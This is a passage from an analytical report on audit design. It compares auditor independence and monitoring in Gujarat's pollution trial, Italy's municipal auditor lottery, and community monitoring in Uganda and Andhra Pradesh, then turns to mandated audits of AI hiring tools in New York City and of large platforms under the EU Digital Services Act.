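About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance. Oxygen-consuming waste in plants' water, for example, fell from an average of about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150. Even the lower figure is far above the limit of 30 for plants whose water gets no further treatment elsewhere.

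The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The estimated effect was close to zero across roughly the cleanest three-quarters of the distribution and exceeded half a standard deviation near the dirtiest end.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, it warned of closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties, which gave them the most to gain from a false one.

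The size of the emissions effect is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

### What the package cannot separate

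Plants in the treatment group got the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The economists had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no back-checks could still invent the readings. If there were back-checks but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. Auditors assigned by lot at the old price could not afford to take the samples.

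The higher fee alone did not cover the cost of doing the work properly. It was about $420 above the going rate, while a proper audit cost the auditor about $520 more per plant than skipping the work. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems can rule out the possibility that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. Across all firms, the difference was 15 points.

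The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling relative to the control group, as expected if the plants were cleaning up. At the start of the second year it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, presumably because auditors reported more honestly once accuracy affected their pay. But the second year also began with a new draw of auditors and with feedback to auditors on their accuracy in the first, so the bonus may not explain the whole increase.

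The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker still. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges back-check some control plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at control plants, apparently because they realised they might be checked there too.

### From the trial to national rules

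In October 2013, Duflo and colleagues were working with Gujarat's regulator to make the reformed system permanent. They recommended assigning auditors by lot, back-checking their work and fixing their fees. Plants would pay into a common pool, and the regulator would treat failure to pay as an offence. The experiment had not tested collecting money from plants, because the researchers had raised the funds for its pool. A pool funded by AI companies to pay their auditors would face the same collection problem.

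Random assignment has since entered Indian national law. Under the Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, authorities must assign auditors to projects at random. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The agency that registers auditors must monitor their performance, but its listed duties do not include back-checks.

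Of the experiment's four changes, the rules clearly require only random assignment, and the Gujarat results cannot show the effect of random assignment alone. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Italy's draw for municipal auditors

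Italy's reform comes closer to testing the effect of assignment alone. Every Italian municipality must have its budget audited, by one auditor if it has fewer than 15,000 inhabitants and by a board of three if it is larger. The auditors serve three-year terms. Besides checking finished accounts, they advise on the budget and tax collection, verify that the municipality is following national fiscal rules, and report to the National Court of Auditors, which can start proceedings against the municipality.

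Italian municipal councils used to choose their own auditors. Since the mayor always has a majority on the council, the mayor made the choice in practice. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a lottery to tighten control of local budgets. A local office of the interior ministry now draws three names for each post from a register of qualified accountants. The municipality must appoint the first person drawn unless that person refuses or is ineligible.

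The reform did not change the auditors' duties or the rules on their pay. National law already set a minimum and a maximum fee, which left mayors little room to reward a friendly auditor. The reform did not add back-checks or accuracy bonuses.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, treats the reform as a natural experiment. Each municipality switched to the lottery when its auditor's term ran out, between December 2012 and 2015. The date depended on when the municipality had appointed auditors in the past, and mayors could not change it. Vannutelli could therefore compare municipalities that had switched with those that had not yet done so. Before the switch, the finances of the two groups had moved in parallel.

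The lottery broke many of the ties between auditors and the places they audited.

| Characteristic | Mayor's choice | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor lived in the municipality | 32% | 1% |
| Auditor served a second term there | 57% | 1% |
| Auditor had the same surname as a local politician | 7% | 1% |
| Average travel time to the municipality | 17 minutes | Over 60 minutes |

After the switch, a municipality's budget surplus, not counting government transfers or interest payments, rose by €16 per person, or 8%. Its debt repayments rose by 8% to 9%. Municipalities achieved this by collecting over 20% more property tax, not by cutting spending. The extra tax came mainly from taxing more property rather than raising rates, and the increase was larger where more buildings had been hidden from the tax authorities. Before the switch, mayors had apparently tolerated some tax evasion, and their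 auditors had let them.

The reform had the largest effects where auditors had probably been too close to the mayor. These were municipalities with poor finances, more corruption investigations, or a previous auditor who lived locally. Effects were also larger where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. There is some evidence that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient, since municipalities improved more if the last auditor chosen before the reform was in a first term and could still be reappointed.

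The true effect may be larger than these estimates, because the control group improved too. Municipalities that were still waiting for the lottery but were close to one that had switched gained about 60% as much as those with new auditors.

### Better finances or more honest accounts?

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found what looks like the opposite result. Reported budget surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per person after the switch, or by €9 to €15 when the most extreme values were excluded. They argue that the earlier accounts had made budgets look better than they were, and that the new auditors made the accounts more accurate.

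To test this, they used Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many sets of genuine figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented figures often depart from this pattern. After the reform, municipal accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to the pattern, but accounts in the country as a whole did not.

The two studies define the surplus differently, but the choice of control group probably matters more. Barone and colleagues included regions with special status, which the reform did not cover, while Vannutelli left them out because they set their own fiscal rules. Most of the fall Barone and colleagues found comes from comparison with those regions. When they compared municipalities that switched at different times, the estimates ranged from a rise of €13 to a fall of €12, depending on how long they required the new auditor to have been in office.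 Among municipalities with more than 15,000 inhabitants, reported surpluses rose by €23 to €36.

Vannutelli's comparison is therefore more convincing as evidence on municipal finances than on the honesty of accounts. Accounts may still have become more honest, at least in the south, and that would not contradict her findings on tax. A strict auditor might first strike out revenue that a municipality will never receive, then press it to collect more from people who owe tax.

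In Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution at plants in the treatment group than at control plants, even though the plants in the treatment group had become cleaner. A regulator with only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had failed.

### Lost expertise

Assigning auditors by lot prevents auditees from choosing one who knows their business. This probably mattered little in Gujarat, where every auditor took the same standard measurements. Italy's municipal auditors need more judgement, and Vannutelli reports in a newer summary of her study that the reform did more good where the new auditor had more expertise.

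The lottery brought in almost 14,000 auditors with no experience of municipal work, but they did surprisingly well. Most were established accountants with as many years in the profession as their predecessors. In small municipalities, the gains came largely from places that drew a newcomer rather than someone who had audited municipalities before. Among competent accountants, independence seems to have mattered more than familiarity with local government.

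Italy also matched skill to difficulty by restricting who could enter each draw. Auditors of the smallest municipalities needed two years as certified accountants. Auditors of municipalities with 15,000 or more inhabitants needed ten years and at least two previous municipal appointments. Finances also improved in these larger municipalities, which newcomers could not audit, so the gains did not come only from bringing in new people.

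Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need a long time to understand an auditee. Random assignment still requires enough qualified auditors to draw from. Italy had more than 150,000 accountants who could apply, whereas only 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. In Italy, about a fifth of the auditors drawn first declined the job, mostly because they lived too far away, but fewer than 3% of municipalities needed a second draw.

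### Cost

Random assignment itself costs little. Duflo and colleagues note that Gujarat's regulator could do it in a spreadsheet. They estimate that the reformed audits cost an extra $580 or so per plant per year. About $180 of that paid for back-checks, and the other $400 paid for travel, sampling and laboratory work that auditors should have been doing already.

The journal article estimates a total cost of about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution-control equipment, against benefits of about $7,300. The benefits are very uncertain. The economists valued cleaner air and water using pollution charges in China and Colombia, which may not reflect the harm in Gujarat. More than 60% of the benefits also come from fewer particles in the air, although the experiment found no statistically significant fall in air pollution overall. Without the reduction in particles, the benefits would be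 about $2,700, still roughly twice the cost. But the costs leave out what plants spent running their equipment, so the net gain is far from certain.

### Collusion after assignment

Assigning auditors by lot does not stop an auditee from bribing or befriending its auditor afterwards. In Italy the auditor stays for three years, which gives the mayor time to do so. But Vannutelli found that the effects appeared as soon as the new auditor arrived and held steady for the whole term, so mayors do not seem to have won their auditors over. She could not measure later effects because every municipality had switched to the lottery by 2015 and new accounting rules took effect the following year.

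Back-checks make a bribe more expensive, since an auditor who takes one risks losing pay or future work. A plant might then bribe the back-checkers too, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their two-year experiment was too short to show whether this would happen. This risk is one reason they advise against very rare back-checks with heavy penalties. With fewer back-checks, there are fewer people to bribe, and each result matters more to the auditor.

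Auditees can also try to change the rules. In December 2019, during negotiations over national budget measures, Italy's larger municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit boards. By then, some special-status regions had adopted weaker versions of the lottery. In Friuli Venezia Giulia, a municipality could choose among the names drawn, and in Sicily the city council ran the draw itself.

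## Community monitoring in Uganda and Andhra Pradesh

The reforms in Gujarat and Italy weakened the ties between professional auditors and auditees. Community monitoring relies instead on users, who have their own reasons to want a service run honestly. In Olken's experiment in Indonesia, invitations to village meetings reduced losses of wages but not of road materials, and comment forms seemed to help only when schools handed them out. Studies of schools and clinics in Uganda, and of public works in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, offer more evidence on which problems users can catch and what happens when they do.

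### School grants in the newspaper

In the early 1990s, Uganda's central government paid a grant for each primary school pupil to cover supplies and other non-wage costs. The money went to district officials, who were required to pass it on to schools. Surveyors visited 250 schools in 1996 and compared their records with the government's payments. Reinikka and Svensson report in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* that the average school had received only 24% of its grant for 1995, and the median school had received nothing. Few parents or teachers knew that the grant existed.

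The government began publishing its monthly transfers to each district in the national newspapers and their local-language editions, so that schools and parents could ask where the money had gone. When surveyors returned in 2002, the average school had received 82% of its grant for the previous year, but about 30% of schools had still received less than two-thirds of theirs.

To find out whether the newspapers had caused the improvement, Reinikka and Svensson tested head teachers on the grant's formula and payment dates. Head teachers who know the rules may also be better managers, so comparing them with less informed colleagues would not isolate the effect of information. Because head teachers who worked closer to a newspaper outlet scored higher, the economists used distance to the nearest outlet alone to predict scores. They then estimated how much more the share of the grant received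 rose at schools with higher predicted scores. A score one standard deviation higher went with an extra rise of 44 percentage points.

This method works only if distance affects grants solely through information. Schools near a newspaper outlet might also be nearer to the district office, for example. In one check, the economists found that enrolment grew faster at schools near an outlet only after the campaign began, which is reassuring. A replication study, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced the diversion of grants and raised enrolment, though the enrolment result depends on a better measure from the economists' later work. It did not support their claim that pupils learned more.

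In development circles, the campaign became a story about how publishing a few figures had almost ended corruption. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that information mattered but points to other reforms in the same years:

- The government had been paying districts one lump sum that combined 24 grants, with no duty to account for the school money. It switched to separate grants, each with its own bank account.
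- Primary schooling became free in 1997 for up to four children per family. Enrolment almost doubled, and parents across the country learned that the government was supposed to pay.
- Donors attached conditions to their aid. One was that three-quarters of schools receive at least half of their non-wage money, and another was that schools and districts post their finances on notice boards.
- The education ministry audited the flow of money from the treasury to the schools.

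Hubbard reports that schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than schools without. Since the average school improved by 58 points, those without newspapers must have improved by more than 40. The campaign could still have caused some of that improvement, because teachers talk to each other and officials could not be sure which schools had seen the figures. Reinikka and Svensson once used this reasoning to credit the campaign with nearly 75% of the improvement. They later dropped the figure, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

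Officials also continued to divert almost as much money as before. The total grant grew from roughly 8 billion shillings to 39 billion, so although a smaller share went missing in 2001 than in 1995, the amount lost was only 12% lower after inflation. But without new safeguards, the losses would probably have grown along with the grant.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The newspaper campaign covered the whole country at once, but researchers could randomize a later programme for rural clinics. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) studied 50 clinics, half of which took part. Local organisations gave villagers a report card on their clinic and held two afternoon meetings about patients' rights and ways to improve the clinic without extra money. Villagers and clinic staff then met and agreed on who would do what, and by when. A year later, villagers were monitoring the participating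 clinics more closely and staff seemed to be working harder. More people used these clinics, and fewer young children died.

Ten years after that programme began, a group of charities repeated it as closely as they could on a larger scale. In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) compared clinics that got the full programme with a control group, 187 clinics in all. The report cards compared each clinic's results with the district average, and local artists drew pictures for villagers who could not read. The organisers returned every six months to check progress. Separate survey teams, who did not know which clinics had received the programme, followed 7,288 households for up to 20 months after it started.

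| | Trial that began in 2004 | Trial that began in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 50 | 187 |
| Average attendance at community meetings | 150 | 100 |
| Deaths before age five in Uganda at the time, per 1,000 births | 117 | 59 |
| Monitoring by villagers | Rose | No detectable change |
| Quality of care | Improved | Improved slightly |
| Use of care | Rose | No detectable change |
| Child deaths | Fell | No detectable change |

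The later trial was large enough for its 95% confidence intervals to exclude improvements of more than 0.07 standard deviations in monitoring, use of care or health. Researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a weak effect. But quality of care rose by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08. Clinics in the programme were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines, perhaps because staff ordered supplies on time or stole less. In the survey, 88% of households named health workers selling medicines on the side as an important reason for poor care.

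Pressure from villagers does not seem to explain these gains. Villagers in the programme were slightly less likely than others to think they would find out if health workers made little effort. Raffler and colleagues conclude that the staff responded directly to the report cards and meetings. However, their index of monitoring was based on attendance at village meetings, whether those meetings discussed the clinic, and whether villagers thought they would hear about lazy or absent staff. It could miss informal pressure, such as a villager speaking privately to a nurse.

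Raffler and colleagues attribute the difference between the trials mainly to the progress Uganda made in the years between them. When many children are dying of treatable illnesses and few families use the clinic, getting more families to use it can save lives. The same pattern appears across six experiments with similar programmes in five countries. Use of care rose in the three places with 78 or more child deaths per 1,000 births, and did not clearly change in the three with 59 or fewer. In the later Ugandan trial, the programme also reduced child deaths in the areas where they had been most common.

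This explanation is plausible, but the six experiments differ in many other ways, and the result for high-mortality areas comes from one of many subgroups. Clinic use could also still have grown in 2014, when about a third of households with a health problem had treated themselves or gone to a traditional healer.

The earlier trial may have overestimated the effect. *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, a paper on the later programme, describes the earlier trial as underpowered because only 25 clinics received the treatment. In a trial that small, an estimate usually has to be large to be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too large. The later trial is the better guide to what such a programme would do today, since child mortality in most African countries is now closer to Uganda's 2014 level than to its 2004 level.

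### Social audits in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh combined villagers' knowledge with professional auditors and formal hearings, whereas the clinic programmes relied on villagers to put pressure on staff. India's national employment guarantee (MGNREGA) pays rural people to work on roads, water conservation and other public projects. The law requires social audits, in which the people a programme is meant to benefit check its spending. Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta (2019), in *Spectators or Participants*, describe Andhra Pradesh as the only state to have made these audits routine, with six rounds in more than 21,000 village councils from 2006 on.

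An audit covers a whole subdistrict and goes through four steps:

1. State and district auditors request the wage logs and project records. They recruit local people who work on the scheme and train them for two days as village auditors.
2. For about a week, the teams visit the workers named in the logs to check their days and pay, and inspect worksites to check the materials.
3. At a public hearing, which the officials who run the scheme must attend, the auditors read out the complaints. Witnesses confirm them and the accused officials reply.
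4. The officer in charge decides who was responsible for each confirmed irregularity.

All this costs no more than 1% of the scheme's spending. *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (Afridi and Iversen, 2014) followed 300 village councils through up to three audits between 2006 and 2010. The table shows the average number of confirmed complaints per council.

| Type of complaint | First audit | Second audit | Third audit |
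|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, such as unpaid wages or invented workers | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Materials, such as missing receipts or projects that did not exist | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| All, including worksite facilities | 5.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

After adjustment for differences between places and years, the increase in materials complaints was statistically significant, but the increase in labour complaints could easily be due to chance. Materials complaints were less common but involved more money, about 29,000 rupees each compared with 10,000 for a labour complaint. There was weak evidence that the average sum in a labour complaint fell between the second and third audits. Spending on the scheme more than doubled over the period, but adjusting for this changed the results little.

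Afridi and Iversen think officials adapted to the audits by moving to kinds of theft harder to detect. But complaints measure what people find and report, so a rise could also mean that auditors and villagers had become better at finding theft. They tried to rule this out by looking only at complaints from the audit teams, whom officials could less easily intimidate. Complaints about missing records still rose, but that could be because the audit teams had also improved with experience.

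The state did not choose the order of the audits by lottery, and the study had no comparison group of unaudited councils, so it cannot show how much officials would have stolen without audits. It does show that irregularities remained common after three rounds.

Officials faced few consequences when audits confirmed a complaint. In the eight districts that Afridi and Iversen studied, audits confirmed about 107,000 irregularities between 2006 and 2013, involving 722 million rupees. Fewer than 1% led to dismissal or criminal action, and about 15% led to a minor penalty such as a fine or a reprimand. By October 2013, the state had recovered only 13% of the money, with district rates ranging from 3% in Warangal to 35% in Medak.

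### What users notice and what they can do about it

Users helped most when they knew exactly what they were owed and could tell whether they had received it. A Ugandan head teacher who had read the published figures could compare them with the money that arrived. A labourer in Andhra Pradesh knew how many days he had worked and what he had been paid. In the first round of audits there, workers and other villagers filed 80% of the labour complaints, while the professional auditors filed 80% of the complaints about materials. Villagers learned with practice, and by the third round 60% of their complaints about materials concerned things that are hard to detect, such as bribes or poor quality.

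Users cannot see some harms, however often they check. Patients can see that a clinic has no medicine but not whether a nurse sold it or the government never sent it. Staff can blame the government, and in Uganda they are often right. Afridi and Iversen also mention an Indian programme that brought parents and teachers together to discuss children's reading but improved neither teaching nor learning, perhaps because lessons are harder for parents to judge than clinics are for patients. Similarly, people who report flaws in an AI system can see its answers but not how the company tested it.

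Free-riding can weaken the monitoring of clinics, since a better clinic also benefits neighbours who never complain. It may also have weakened the monitoring of road materials in Indonesia. In the later Ugandan trial, fewer than 20% of households in participating villages had heard of the meetings. Raffler and colleagues doubt that this was decisive, since the 100 people who attended a typical meeting should have been enough to put pressure on a handful of staff. Whether people have their own money at stake may matter more. Ugandan parents once paid more than half of the cost of primary schools, which may be why the schools kept fairly good accounts. A World Bank evaluation suggested that abolishing fees weakened parents' incentive to monitor school funds.

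Local elites can also silence complaints. Hubbard cites an evaluation of a related Ugandan grant for school buildings, which found that publishing information worked only where people were literate and assertive enough to use it. In very poor communities, officials could buy off people who might complain. Another report found that head teachers with high local status kept taking grant money, often together with district officials. Outside auditors and compulsory hearings make this harder. Development Pathways' *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection India Case Study* concludes from Andhra Pradesh that the state probably has to lead such audits where local elites are strong.

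Finally, users rarely have the power to punish anyone. In Uganda, villagers could not dismiss nurses, though local health officials could discipline them. When these officials attended the meetings in the later trial, the effect on quality of care almost doubled, while villagers' monitoring did not change. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so this evidence is only suggestive. It is consistent with Buntaine and Daniels's *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, which argues for joining the two approaches because citizens experience poor service directly and public institutions can impose credible penalties.

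In Andhra Pradesh, public shame may have partly replaced formal penalties for junior staff. Field assistants, who were blamed for most labour irregularities at the hearings, usually lived in the village and had to face their neighbours afterwards. More senior officials, who were probably involved in the larger thefts of materials, usually lived elsewhere. The state created a vigilance office in 2010 to follow up on the hearings, but the low figures for dismissals and recovered money include the office's first three years.

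## Compulsory audits of deployed AI: New York hiring tools and EU platforms

In Andhra Pradesh, officials were audited repeatedly but seldom faced consequences for what the auditors confirmed. Two newer laws require yearly audits of AI systems already in use. New York City requires them for software that screens job applicants, and the European Union (EU) requires them for the largest online platforms, whose algorithms rank and remove what people see. Neither scheme has a control group, so the evidence comes mostly from what employers, platforms and auditors have published. A state agency has also checked New York City's work.

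### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits coverage to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers need an audit even if they use the tool only for early screening. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated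 Employment Decision Tools* (2023), they don't need one to search a résumé database for people who have not applied.

Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, because the law covers an employer that gives the software's score slightly more weight than an interview but not one that weights them equally.

The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people from each group, and then an impact ratio:

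impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. These figures come from a worked example in the city's rule:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
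|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. The ratio for the women in the last row is just under 0.8, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected eight of the 17 instead of seven. Because ratios for small groups are unstable, the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

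A high impact ratio does not show that a tool chooses staff well, since software that picked applicants at random would also score close to 1. The required calculations don't cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and whether to examine the whole hiring process or only the software.

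The employer is responsible for having the audit done, but the software's vendor can arrange it, and several employers can share one audit if they contribute their own data. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. The audited party pays the auditor, as in Gujarat, where auditors filed many false readings under this arrangement.

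Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website, with the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the source of the data. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the penalty is $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

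Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men complies by publishing that result, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### Employers that posted nothing

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

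The data do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, or might have decided that the software did not influence its decisions enough to be covered. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have withheld a completed audit or posted it where the students did not look. Employers with no visible notice might have emailed one to applicants. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

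Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios before their search began.

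Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad result, because a low ratio could be used against them in a discrimination case. Damages might far exceed the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. In Brazil, by contrast, the audit agency published its own reports, so mayors could not hide bad ones.

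Publication was still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audit reports up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had a public report.

Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the output, and that employers file their reports in a common public repository. With both changes, a missing report would be much stronger evidence of a breach. They also see some benefit in the current law because it makes employers measure what their tools do. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

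### State auditors check the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results.

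The state's review resembled a back-check, except that it tested the regulator instead of the auditor. If all 17 problems were real violations and included the one the city found, the city had caught about 6% of them. The true figure could be higher, because the state auditors had identified only potential violations. City staff judged these cases without using their enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, though they could have done both.

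The choice of companies was a more serious weakness than the missed problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and a civil liberties group. An employer that ignored the law entirely therefore faced little risk of enforcement unless somebody complained.

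Complaints were unlikely to fill this gap. The state auditors made test calls to the city's public hotline, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Most applicants also have no way of knowing that software ranked them or how much weight the employer gave the ranking. In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

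The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review posted audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations on the state's list. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to search for violations on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave it no such power.

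The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who took office in January 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's interests and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October news report in The Chief, describes Levine's approach to AI as enforcing existing laws.

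None of the department's first cases under Levine's tougher approach was about hiring software. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reviews these cases, which concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay and illegal fees charged by employment agencies. One employment agency had to pay more than $2.2 million in civil penalties. If the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144, the fine has attracted little notice.

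### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which is separate from its rules for general-purpose AI models, puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each one individually. The duties cover how these services moderate content, recommend posts and label advertising, and how they assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.

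Article 37 of the Act requires an independent audit of these duties at least once a year. It works as follows:

1. **Choice and payment.** The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Under the Commission's detailed rules, which EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* summarises, the platform must also verify that the auditor is capable and independent.
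2. **Limits on the relationship.** An audit firm may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row. It may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result.
3. **Opinion.** The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes.
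4. **Reply.** Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the platform must adopt an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but it has to give reasons and describe what it will do instead.
5. **Publication.** The platform must publish the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and details that could endanger security or harm users, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full text.

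Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), for example, is marked as a non-confidential version.

The limits on side business matter because an auditor that hopes to sell consulting work to a platform may go easy on it. The limit on tenure is loose, and even Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from filing dishonest reports.

### What the first two rounds found

The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, auditors assessed the services against 178 obligations. KPMG reports that 18 of the 19 received either an adverse opinion (non-compliant overall) or a qualified one (compliant except in certain respects).

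The EU audits may have had other flaws, but platforms were not simply buying clean reports, as many plants in Gujarat had done. Still, a platform can get a bad opinion for failing just one of its many obligations, so the number of bad opinions is a poor measure of how serious the failures were. A bad opinion also does little to embarrass a platform when almost every other platform gets one too.

The DSA Observatory, an outside research project that follows the Act, criticized the first audits in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and called for improvements by auditors and regulators. The paper welcomes a few disclosures, including the benchmarks platforms had set for their own compliance. Publishing these lets outsiders judge how demanding they are. But if an auditor accepts an easy benchmark, a platform can pass without doing what the Act intended.

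The second round of audits, in November 2025, covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation obligations than on any others.

The social network X provided the clearest test of the auditor's independence. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other platforms' auditors and found against X on matters that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then replaced FTI with BDO instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. X may have wanted a more lenient auditor, though companies also change auditors over price or workload. Article 37 does not stop a platform from replacing a strict auditor, and other audit firms can see that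 X replaced FTI after a critical audit.

The DSA Observatory also doubts how seriously the Commission takes the audits. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, over a misleading verification badge, a deficient advertising archive and barriers to researchers. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits did not prompt the case, though they may have added evidence.

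### A duty to be audited and a chance of being caught

The two laws both require yearly audits, but they differ in who can escape one and in what happens to the results.

| | New York hiring tools | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability | Certain on paper, but the employer judges whether its tool is covered | Certain for every designated service |
| Predictability | The employer arranges the date | Yearly, with the obligations known in advance |
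| Publication | The employer posts a summary on its own site | The platform publishes a redacted report, and regulators see all of it |
| Choice and payment of auditor | Employer or vendor | Platform |
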